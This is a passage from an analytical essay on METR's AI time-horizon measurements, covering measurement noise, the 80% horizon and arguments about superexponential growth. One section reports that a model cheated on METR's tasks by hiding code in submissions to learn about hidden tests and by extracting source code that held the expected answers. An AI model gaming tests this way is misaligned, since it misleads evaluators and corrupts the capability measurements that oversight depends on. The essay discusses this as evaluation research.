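| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1, corrected March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 1.1, May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |
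| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 1.1, June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs both tasks that the AI passes and tasks that it fails. The passes put a lower limit on the horizon, and the failures put an upper limit on it. If an AI passed everything, a horizon of 100 hours would fit the results well, and 1,000 hours would fit them even better. Opus 4.6 came close enough to passing everything that the top of its interval is more than five times the estimate, while the estimate is less than two and a half times the bottom.

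Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so it reported Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". The narrower interval for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6 is little reassurance, because resampling the existing tasks can't show how the model would do on 40-hour tasks when the suite has none. Time Horizon 1.1 helped only briefly, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it "nearly saturated".

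The suite has so few hard tasks that a handful can change the estimate. About 15 percent of the suite is public. When METR left those tasks out, most models' horizons moved by only 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. So the scores seem real, but Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at that kind of problem.

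In November 2026 METR released an updated chart that includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. In one test METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests give METR some failures to measure again, which it badly needed, but an AI could fail one of the new tasks either because the task is long or because it requires good judgement.

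Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis is a reason for caution about any horizon that METR estimates from longer tasks. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, whereas the reanalysis estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, mostly because it corrected the estimates for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

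Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours. If there is, a modest improvement in the underlying models could raise horizons from 40 hours to 400, and a forecaster would mistake a quirk of the tasks for a surge in ability. If there is a steep stretch instead, a forecaster would mistake a quirk of the tasks for a slowdown in progress.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

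METR normally scores such runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raised the horizon above 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The top of that last interval is more than five years of full-time work, though the longest task in the suite takes less than a week. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

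Each of the three scoring rules can bias the measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure probably understates what the model can do. Counting cheats as successes mixes skill at programming with skill at breaking tests. Discarding them works only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could have solved as on those it couldn't. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a strong model.

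For a forecast, 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with those for other models, because METR scored them by the same rule. It is still a poor guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol could do when it tried to follow the instructions. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, and concluded that the model's abilities weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. That seems sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the measurement can't also serve as new evidence for the trend.

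METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact phrasing of a task can also change how often a model cheats. Two labs could get different horizons for the same model on the same tasks because one stated the rules more firmly.

### The 80 percent horizon

METR also publishes the length of task at which it expects an AI to succeed 80 percent of the time. It gets this figure from the same curve:

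80% horizon = h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β)

With a 4-hour horizon, the 80 percent horizon is 1 hour if *β* is 1 and 15 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

People tend to treat the two horizons as separate measurements, but both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and can't bend at one end without moving at the other. As Kwa notes, an AI's 80 percent horizon can therefore fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, even if it is exactly as reliable as before on easy ones. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that the model was mainly better at longer tasks. That may be true, but the shape of the curve could also have lowered the 80 percent figure.

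Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, so in its March note METR tried altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The odd result comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so even a few careless failures greatly worsen its fit. The fitting procedure therefore produces a shallower curve, which moves the 80 percent point towards shorter tasks and the 50 percent point towards longer ones. When the failures disappear, both shifts reverse.

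METR tried about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional careless mistakes and methods that assume no particular shape. The reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Correcting for noise in the human times would also raise the 80 percent horizons, perhaps by about a fifth. So the published 80 percent horizons are probably too short and the strongest models' 50 percent horizons too long, which would make the real gap between them smaller than the published one.

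The version that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks gave every AI the same steepness, *β*. If *β* is the same, the 80 percent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon and adds no information about any particular AI. A forecaster who sees both figures double should count that as one piece of evidence.

### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, objects that METR's headline chart is based on a success rate of only 50 percent, which few people would accept from an accountant or a braking system. He is right that this is too low for judging what an AI can take over today, and METR's own researchers agree. Kwa points out that some tasks aren't worth automating below a success rate of 98 percent, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

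The objection matters less when the chart is used for forecasting. METR chose a threshold that it could measure. Passes and failures are equally common around the 50 percent point, so a modest number of tasks can locate it. A stricter threshold mainly lowers the line, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months and the gap stays the same, AIs will reach a given task length at 80 percent reliability about two years after they reach it at 50 percent. That delay matters a lot to someone planning for 2028, but it wouldn't turn a forecast of fast progress into one of stagnation.

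A 50% success rate is also less alarming when the same tasks fail on every run. A company that learns which jobs an AI handles reliably can give it those and leave the rest to people. If failures were random, the company would have to check all of the AI's work.

Marcus's point is strongest for the very high reliability that much real work demands, because METR has no measurement at that level. Putting the two published horizons for Opus 4.5 into METR's formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about 7 seconds, but that figure mostly reflects the shape METR chose for the curve.

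Kwa estimates that measuring the 99 percent horizon directly would require roughly 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, but the whole suite has 228. An AI with a true success rate of exactly 99 percent would pass 300 tasks in a row about 5 percent of the time, so even a perfect score on 300 tasks is only just enough to show that an AI's true rate is above 99 percent. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2 percent of them were broken, no AI could score above 98 percent, and METR would estimate every model's 99 percent horizon at zero.

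METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. The 50 and 80 percent figures make that a reasonable guess, but they support it only weakly because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Anyone whose forecast depends on AI working unsupervised at 99 percent reliability should widen their range of dates considerably.

### Which differences are noise

Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the best one, 10 percent above it or 20 percent above it. The width of the intervals suggests that much larger gaps should be ignored too, since each estimate could be off by a factor of two either way. If the errors in two estimates were independent, one horizon would have to be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

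The errors aren't independent, however, because all the AIs take the same tests. If METR has labelled a five-hour task as a ten-hour one, every AI that passes it gets the same undeserved credit, and some of the mistake cancels when a forecaster compares two of them. METR hasn't published a general figure for how much cancels. The necessary ratio would fall from 2.7 to 2 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to about 1.6 if the correlation were 0.75.

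A workable rule for comparing two models' time horizons is to ignore a gap below 25 percent, treat a gap between 25 percent and a factor of two as weak evidence of a difference, and treat a larger one as real. The rule applies only if METR used the same suite, fitting method and treatment of cheating for both models, and if both horizons are well below 16 hours. Above 16 hours, the measurement shows only that a horizon is at least that long, so a forecaster shouldn't rank the models by their central estimates.

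Errors shared across models can distort the trend in a whole series of results. If the human times for the longest tasks are too high, every recent model will look too good, and five results in a row above the old trend may all come from the same mislabelled tasks. Timing more people on long tasks would fix this, but testing more models wouldn't.

Opus 4.6 is a borderline case for the rule, because its 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours, and the 12-hour estimate was already near the upper limit of what the task suite can measure. Lee concluded that the new model was better but that nobody could tell by how much. A forecaster who had moved a date because of that doubling alone would have moved it too far.

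## Why task length might grow faster than exponentially

These measurements are very noisy, and forecasts of an early Automated Coder depend heavily on theory. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he now puts about 90 percent probability on superexponential growth, up from 45 percent in the model behind *AI 2027*. He added that this belief isn't very sensitive to the past data. It rests mainly on two arguments about what long tasks require.

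### Adding up the doublings

Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes a time *T*, and each later doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take:

T + Td + Td² + … + Tdⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum by *d* and subtracting the result from the original, which cancels everything except the first term and Tdⁿ. If *d* is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the horizon becomes infinite after T ÷ (1 − d), which is 40 months if *T* is 4 months and *d* is 0.9. Kokotajlo proposed a *d* of 0.9 soon after METR published its first horizons in 2025, and a quick calculation he did with Lifland then suggested AGI in 2028.

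The table gives the months needed when the first doubling takes four.

| d | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.4 | 17.9 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 35.1 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 19.6 | 38.2 | 72.8 | 400 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 | never |
| 1.1 | 24.4 | 63.7 | 229 | never |

Growth with a *d* of 0.99 is technically superexponential, but it completes ten doublings less than two months sooner than plain exponential growth, so the term is not very informative without a value for *d*. A low *d* also makes it less important to know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Ten more doublings, which raise the required horizon about a thousandfold, add 40 months if *d* is 1 but only 9 months if *d* is 0.9.

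### Months or effective compute

Kokotajlo's 2025 suggestion was about growth over calendar time, whereas the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes growth that is superexponential in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Each doubling of the horizon requires some number of orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of effective compute, and *d* is the ratio of that number to the number for the previous doubling.

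Suppose a doubling costs 0.3 orders of magnitude and a company adds 0.9 a year, so the doubling takes four months. With a *d* of 0.9, the next doubling costs 0.27. It takes 3.6 months if the company keeps up its pace. If the pace has slipped to 0.81 a year, it takes four months again, and METR's chart shows a straight line. In general:

ratio of successive doubling times in months = d ÷ g

Here *g* is the company's pace during the later doubling divided by its pace during the earlier one. Slower growth in computing power or research staff pushes *g* below 1, so task length can grow superexponentially in effective compute and still look exponential over calendar time. AI that speeds up AI research raises *g* above 1, which can bend METR's line upward even when *d* is exactly 1.

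### Fewer skills left to learn

In his main argument for a *d* below 1, Kokotajlo imagines AIs that almost always complete tasks that take a professional 10 years but can't do tasks that take 160. It seems odd that they would need four more doublings, and another couple of years, to close that gap. If an AI fails only beyond a certain length, it presumably lacks some skill that shorter tasks don't require. People have a finite number of skills that AIs lack. Many are first needed for tasks that take minutes or hours, fewer for tasks that take between one and ten days, and hardly any for tasks that take several years. If AIs gained the missing skills at a constant rate, successive doublings of task length would take less and less time.

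Lifland thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks involves learning a lot of different things, while going from 100-year to 500-year tasks mostly takes slightly better planning and error correction, which help at many points in the same project. To choose *d*, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps were before looking at what value they implied. He then fitted *d* to those judgements, with a little weight on matching past data. Filan suggested that someone with other intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland replied that this was an unavoidable problem for now.

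The weakest assumption is that AIs learn at a constant rate. Companies train AIs partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and long tasks allow fewer attempts. An AI practising on eight-month projects might need more than two months to finish a single one, which makes a two-month doubling time hard to imagine. There are also fewer examples of very long projects than of short ones. There may be fewer skills to learn at that length, but each may be harder to learn, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

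Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, doubted that task length would grow superexponentially without feedback from automated AI research. He rejected the premise that people have "meta-skills" that let them manage projects of any length, and he thought it unreasonable to put more than about 5 percent on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Lifland mostly agreed with him about the data but said that much of his own belief in superexponential growth came from the skills argument, so they disagree mainly about how people do long projects.

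*Are AI Time Horizons Inherently Superexponential?* offers some support for Hilton. It says that people very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback, and that much of the work happens in teams. Some of what looks like one person's skill at managing a year-long project may therefore come from the organisation around them.

The same essay discusses the week-long work trials that some employers use to hire for jobs lasting years. These trials are useful because people who do well for a week tend to do well for months. AIs can already pass many such trials but can't do the jobs. METR's day-long tasks look more like a work trial than like a day at work, so by the time an AI can handle a real week of work, its measured horizon may be several months. If *d* does fall below 1 at some level of real-world skill, the change could appear on METR's chart much later than Kokotajlo's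 argument suggests.

Even so, the essay describes superexponential growth as fairly plausible, especially for AI research. Its author guesses that few projects inside AI companies last more than a year and that most last less than six months. An AI could take over that work without the skills for a ten-year project.

### How long tasks go wrong

The skills argument treats failure on a long task as a missing ability. An AI could also have every ability it needs and simply slip up somewhere along the way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple version of this idea fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve. The AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time:

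chance of success = (1 ÷ 2)^(t ÷ h)

As before, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, which now works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An AI with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why it can't do a two-day task by doing a one-day task twice. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of it.

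The success rate of METR's human participants fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they were still above 20 percent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes. Alternatively, the average may mix strong participants with weak ones, which would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant failure rate.

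In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for AIs too, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that raises t ÷ h in the formula to a power *k*. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated a *k* of about 0.6 for AIs and 0.37 for people, so a person with the same 50 percent horizon as an AI would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

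Hilton has a different explanation for failure. In Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a longer task is harder because it is more likely to contain one especially difficult part. Picture the AI drawing *m* random numbers and the task drawing *n*, with *n* proportional to the task's length. The AI succeeds if it has the highest number of all, and since every draw is equally likely to be the highest:

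chance of success = m ÷ (m + n)

This is METR's logistic curve with a steepness *β* of 1. When fitted to METR's data, *β* ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for AIs and was 0.56 for people. Most values were a little below 1, as we would expect if the recorded task lengths were noisy.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Hardest subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 80% |
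| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 times the horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 6% |

The constant-failure-rate model leaves out recovery from small errors, and the hardest-subtask model leaves out failures on the easier parts. Ord replied to Hilton that a more natural model would have the AI face the subtasks one at a time, each with its own difficulty. Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* uses a more general model of this kind, which multiplies together the chances of doing each step well enough given the steps before it. This model accounted for similarities between AIs that METR's curve had left unexplained, but similar patterns among the tasks remained unexplained.

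None of these models determines *d* by itself. In Hilton's model, doubling the horizon takes twice as many draws. The idea comes from research on the board game Hex, in which an agent with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the time, as if the number of draws were proportional to computing power. If draws were also proportional to effective compute, every doubling of the horizon would require the same proportional increase in effective compute, and *d* would be 1.

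If an AI is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, halving its failure rate doubles its horizon, and error correction could make each halving easier than the last. Suppose an AI catches 90 percent of its otherwise fatal mistakes and improves by one percentage point a month. After five months it catches 95 percent, so half as many get through and its horizon has doubled. The next doubling comes at 97.5 percent, after another two and a half months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so *d* is 0.5 and the horizon becomes infinite at month ten. This result depends entirely on the assumption of steady improvement, and the last few mistakes are probably the hardest to catch.

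Redwood Research argued in 2026 that AIs were already well into this kind of growth on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The AI writes a set of tests and keeps revising its program until the tests pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50 percent horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, though he thought the 90 percent horizon was much lower. This is the best real example of the mechanism so far, but it comes from the tasks where an AI can most easily find its own mistakes. An AI may have nothing to test against on a project whose flaws appear only after a year of use.

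### Can a horizon be infinite?

The other common argument for a *d* below 1 is that if AI eventually becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. Exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, so at some point the growth must be faster than exponential.

*Are AI Time Horizons Inherently Superexponential?* objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires superexponential growth, someone who sees exponential growth could equally conclude that the current path doesn't lead to superintelligence.

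The argument may also be more about the measure than about AI progress. If researchers had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think per move to beat the best one, the figure would have climbed for decades and become infinite soon after IBM's Deep Blue, even though the quality of computer chess improved without any sudden jump. Similarly, an infinite time horizon could mark the date when AI overtakes people without bringing that date any closer. Someone who had assumed that a finite horizon was enough for AGI should even forecast a later date if they now require an infinite one. The skills argument at least partly avoids this problem because it gives a reason why the remaining progress might be easier.

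Whether the horizon can become infinite depends on how success is judged. METR uses an absolute standard, a 50 percent chance of success. For that horizon to be infinite, an AI's chance of success would have to stay at 50 percent or higher no matter how long the task was. An AI with a 99 percent chance of completing a million-year task would have only about a 90 percent chance of completing ten in a row. With any fixed risk of an unrecoverable error, the chance of success eventually falls below 50 percent as tasks get longer, so the horizon could be enormous but not infinite.

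Kokotajlo prefers to define an AI's horizon relative to humans. An AI has a horizon of *X* if a customer is better off using it for coding tasks much shorter than *X* and hiring a person for tasks much longer than *X*. Once the AI is the better choice at every length, no finite *X* fits. He argues that anyone who insists on an exponential trend needs another interpretation of the horizon. He also allows that the horizon could jump to infinity suddenly, in which case a smooth curve would represent uncertainty about when the jump will happen.

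The two standards can differ greatly on very long tasks because METR times only the people who succeed. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many excellent mathematicians had failed. An AI that solved half of all problems like that would have an absolute horizon of about seven years and would be far better than nearly every human mathematician.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* turns the relative standard into a number by finding the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. In terms of METR's formula, with *h* and *β* for the AI and *h′* and *β′* for people:

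log of the crossing length = (β log h − β′ log h′) ÷ (β − β′)

When the two curves are equally steep, the denominator is zero and the curves never cross. If the AI also has the longer 50 percent horizon, it outperforms people at every task length, even though both still fail more often as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for METR's participants, and the curves crossed at about four and a half hours.

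For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curves crossed at 440 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve was almost as shallow as the human one, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. According to the essay, that figure shouldn't be taken literally, because both the AI and the people would have almost no chance of success on tasks that long. METR also believes that its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If they could have passed 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent on the fitted curve, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would drop to 36 minutes. A relative horizon can certainly become infinite, but the human data are too weak to show whether it has.

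It is unclear whether AIs are becoming more like people on long tasks. Lifland expects the success curve to flatten as AIs improve at long projects, but told Filan that this may not be happening yet. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 is nearly as flat as the human one. However, Hamilton's *k* for the same model is close to that of other AIs, and *k* has changed little over the years. Ord was puzzled by the mismatch and suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

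### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback from AI research is a separate reason to expect shorter doubling times. Better AI helps produce better algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster and raises *g* above 1. If strong enough, this effect would bend METR's line upward even if the skills argument were wrong.

The effect of AI speeding up AI research is easy to overstate, as the original *AI 2027* model did by neglecting diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so an AI that doubles the speed of software research won't keep doubling the growth rate of software efficiency. In Lifland's extreme case, an AI that would speed up today's research a million times makes very little progress because algorithms are already almost as good as they can be by the time it is working.

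Doublings can keep getting shorter without more chips only if each software improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. The AI Futures Project tested this in its December 2025 model by assuming full automation of AI research and letting only the AI's research taste improve. With median settings, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations, so in this model research taste alone could sustain the acceleration but probably would not.

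Forecasters also have to avoid counting the feedback twice. Programmers were already using AI during the period METR's trend covers, so the trend includes whatever help they got. A forecaster who picks a low *d* to match a recent acceleration, then adds a further speed-up for AI's help with research, may be counting the same effect both times.

### Slower growth in compute

Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the recent rate forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to the time horizon. In their model, computing power helps in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Because horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, the model implies that:

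future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

The growth rates here are logarithmic. If the growth rate of computing power halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this idea by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, which corresponds to a *d* of 1. Ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, which is weak evidence for a *d* above 1. But the test covered only two families, and their horizons were far shorter than those the skills argument concerns.

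Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own 2025 spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. Their model projected a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and a seven-year delay at 80 percent reliability. Delays are greater for longer horizons and stricter reliability standards because more of the necessary doublings fall in the slow period. When the model included the levelling-off, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The proportional rule is more useful than the projected dates, which depend on one company's plans from 2025.

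The rule assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress in algorithms, which excludes a software-only singularity. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers in the calculation, they found that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent. They used OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6 times a year, but a workforce of AI researchers could grow far faster, and that is the case Lifland and Kokotajlo care about.

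A slowdown matters less when *d* is low, because more of the doublings happen before it begins. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026, the next doubling takes four months, and the growth rate of compute halves at the end of 2028. If *d* is 0.9, the horizon reaches three years of full-time work just before the slowdown. If *d* is 1, the horizon is only about six months of work when the slowdown begins. Each doubling then takes eight months, so the horizon takes about 20 more months to reach three years.

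## Testing whether measured growth is exponential or faster

Arguments about skills and error correction don't determine *d*, so forecasters try to estimate it from METR's measurements. Some people think it is already visible there. In July 2026, *The twilight of the chatbots* described METR's measure and two similar ones as rising at a "better than exponential rate". METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) accepted that growth should eventually become superexponential, but warned that there was little data on how strongly superexponential it would be and that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to this.

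### Four shapes and what they predict

If the horizon has had a constant doubling time since 2019, it follows a single straight line on a logarithmic chart. The line may instead have steepened once, probably around 2024, and stayed straight since. It may also be curving upward continuously, which would be superexponential growth, or it may be about to level off.

The table shows the forecast for each shape. The single line uses METR's 196-day doubling time for the whole series, and the steeper line uses the 131 days METR found for models since 2023. The upward bend starts with a doubling time of 131 days and uses a *d* of 0.9. The plateau assumes the horizon is already halfway to its ceiling.

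| Shape | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Steeper once | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Upward bend | 8.6 times | about 210 times |
| Plateau | under 2 times | under 2 times |

After one year, the steeper line and the upward bend differ by only about 25 percent, too little for METR's method to distinguish them reliably. After two years, they differ by more than a factor of four.

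A single change of slope can also look like continuous acceleration in retrospect. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to the end of 2023, then every three months in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time through the end of 2025 is 5.1 months measured from the start of 2019, 3.7 months from the start of 2023 and 3 months from the start of 2024. It falls only because later starting dates include less of the slow period, and growth did not accelerate within 2024 and 2025. A smooth curve fitted to the whole history will still bend upward, so extrapolating it will predict further acceleration.

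One check is to divide the period after the suspected break into two halves and compare their doubling times. Exponential growth that sped up once, at the break, has the same doubling time in both halves, while superexponential growth has a shorter one in the second. However, this leaves only a handful of models in each half.

### METR's fits

METR's estimates from January 2026 show the same falling pattern. The brackets give 95 percent intervals where METR published them.

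| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole series agree partly because they share data. METR re-ran only 14 of its 33 models, all from 2023 or later, on the new tasks and reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A straight line fitted the combined series slightly less well than the old one.

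Changing the tasks cut the measured doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. With a *d* of 0.9, two successive doublings would shorten it by about as much, so revising the test produced an effect as large as the one forecasters are looking for.

METR has compared how well different curves fit, but only for models released up to March 2025, before most of the recent fast growth. An exponential fitted much better than either a linear trend or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. *Think Fast* (June 2026) measured the horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The fits were closer there, with the exponential explaining 87 percent of the variation and the hyperbola 82 percent. When the researchers resampled the data, the date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite varied widely, which is partly why they preferred the exponential.

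The choice of measure can also change the answer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses a human-relative definition of the horizon and finds that it doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the essay's author argued that the relative horizon is probably growing hyperbolically while METR's own measure is probably growing exponentially. The two fits are compatible, though the relative one depends on METR's weak data about people's success on long tasks.

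Few people have fitted a new growth rate since the summer of 2026, because METR's original tasks can no longer measure the strongest models. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still calibrated its model with METR's January doubling times.

### The case for one change of slope

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January update, estimated that time horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, compared with every seven months before 2024. As a check, the essay compared this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Progress on the index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of coding tasks caused the whole speedup.

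The essay attributes the faster doublings to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Companies began using it heavily to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Because they started from a small base, they could quickly multiply the computing power they used for it. That growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget. The author therefore expected a return towards seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, but allowed that growth could instead become superexponential.

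On this account, horizons would grow faster for a while, then return to the old growth rate but remain above the old trend. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave them about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings. A commenter thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80 percent horizons, where Claude Opus 4.6 lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 despite its surprisingly long 50 percent horizon. This is some reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 marked a new acceleration, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown because a few failures on easy tasks strongly affect the 80 percent figure.

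### Fitting the whole dataset at once

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line through the estimates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) combines the two steps in a Bayesian model of a kind long used in educational testing. Each AI gets an ability score and each task gets a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, plus a random amount, because some hour-long tasks are much harder than others. Ability follows a chosen curve over time.

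Moss fitted four curves: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic that bends upward, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four did about equally well at predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts of when AI would reach a given horizon differed much more. Moss considered 125 years as one possible horizon that an Automated Coder would need.

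| Curve for ability | Average date, one month | Average date, 125 years | 95% range, 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | none given |

The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. Moss acknowledged that the ranges are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exact.

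The fitted power law bent upward, and Moss found no support in it for slower-than-exponential growth. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, as the horizon does when *d* is constant and below 1. The estimated date hardly moved from the range Moss had assumed beforehand, so the data provided almost no information about the date that matters most to someone who thinks *d* is low.

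A METR researcher replied that Moss had left out models from before 2023. With data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, the researcher expected the best fits to be a straight line and a power law with only a slight upward bend. That would count substantially against a strong bend, since a curve that fits three years of fast growth must also fit the four slower years before them. Moss then added the older results, and the four curves still scored about the same, but the older models produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well.

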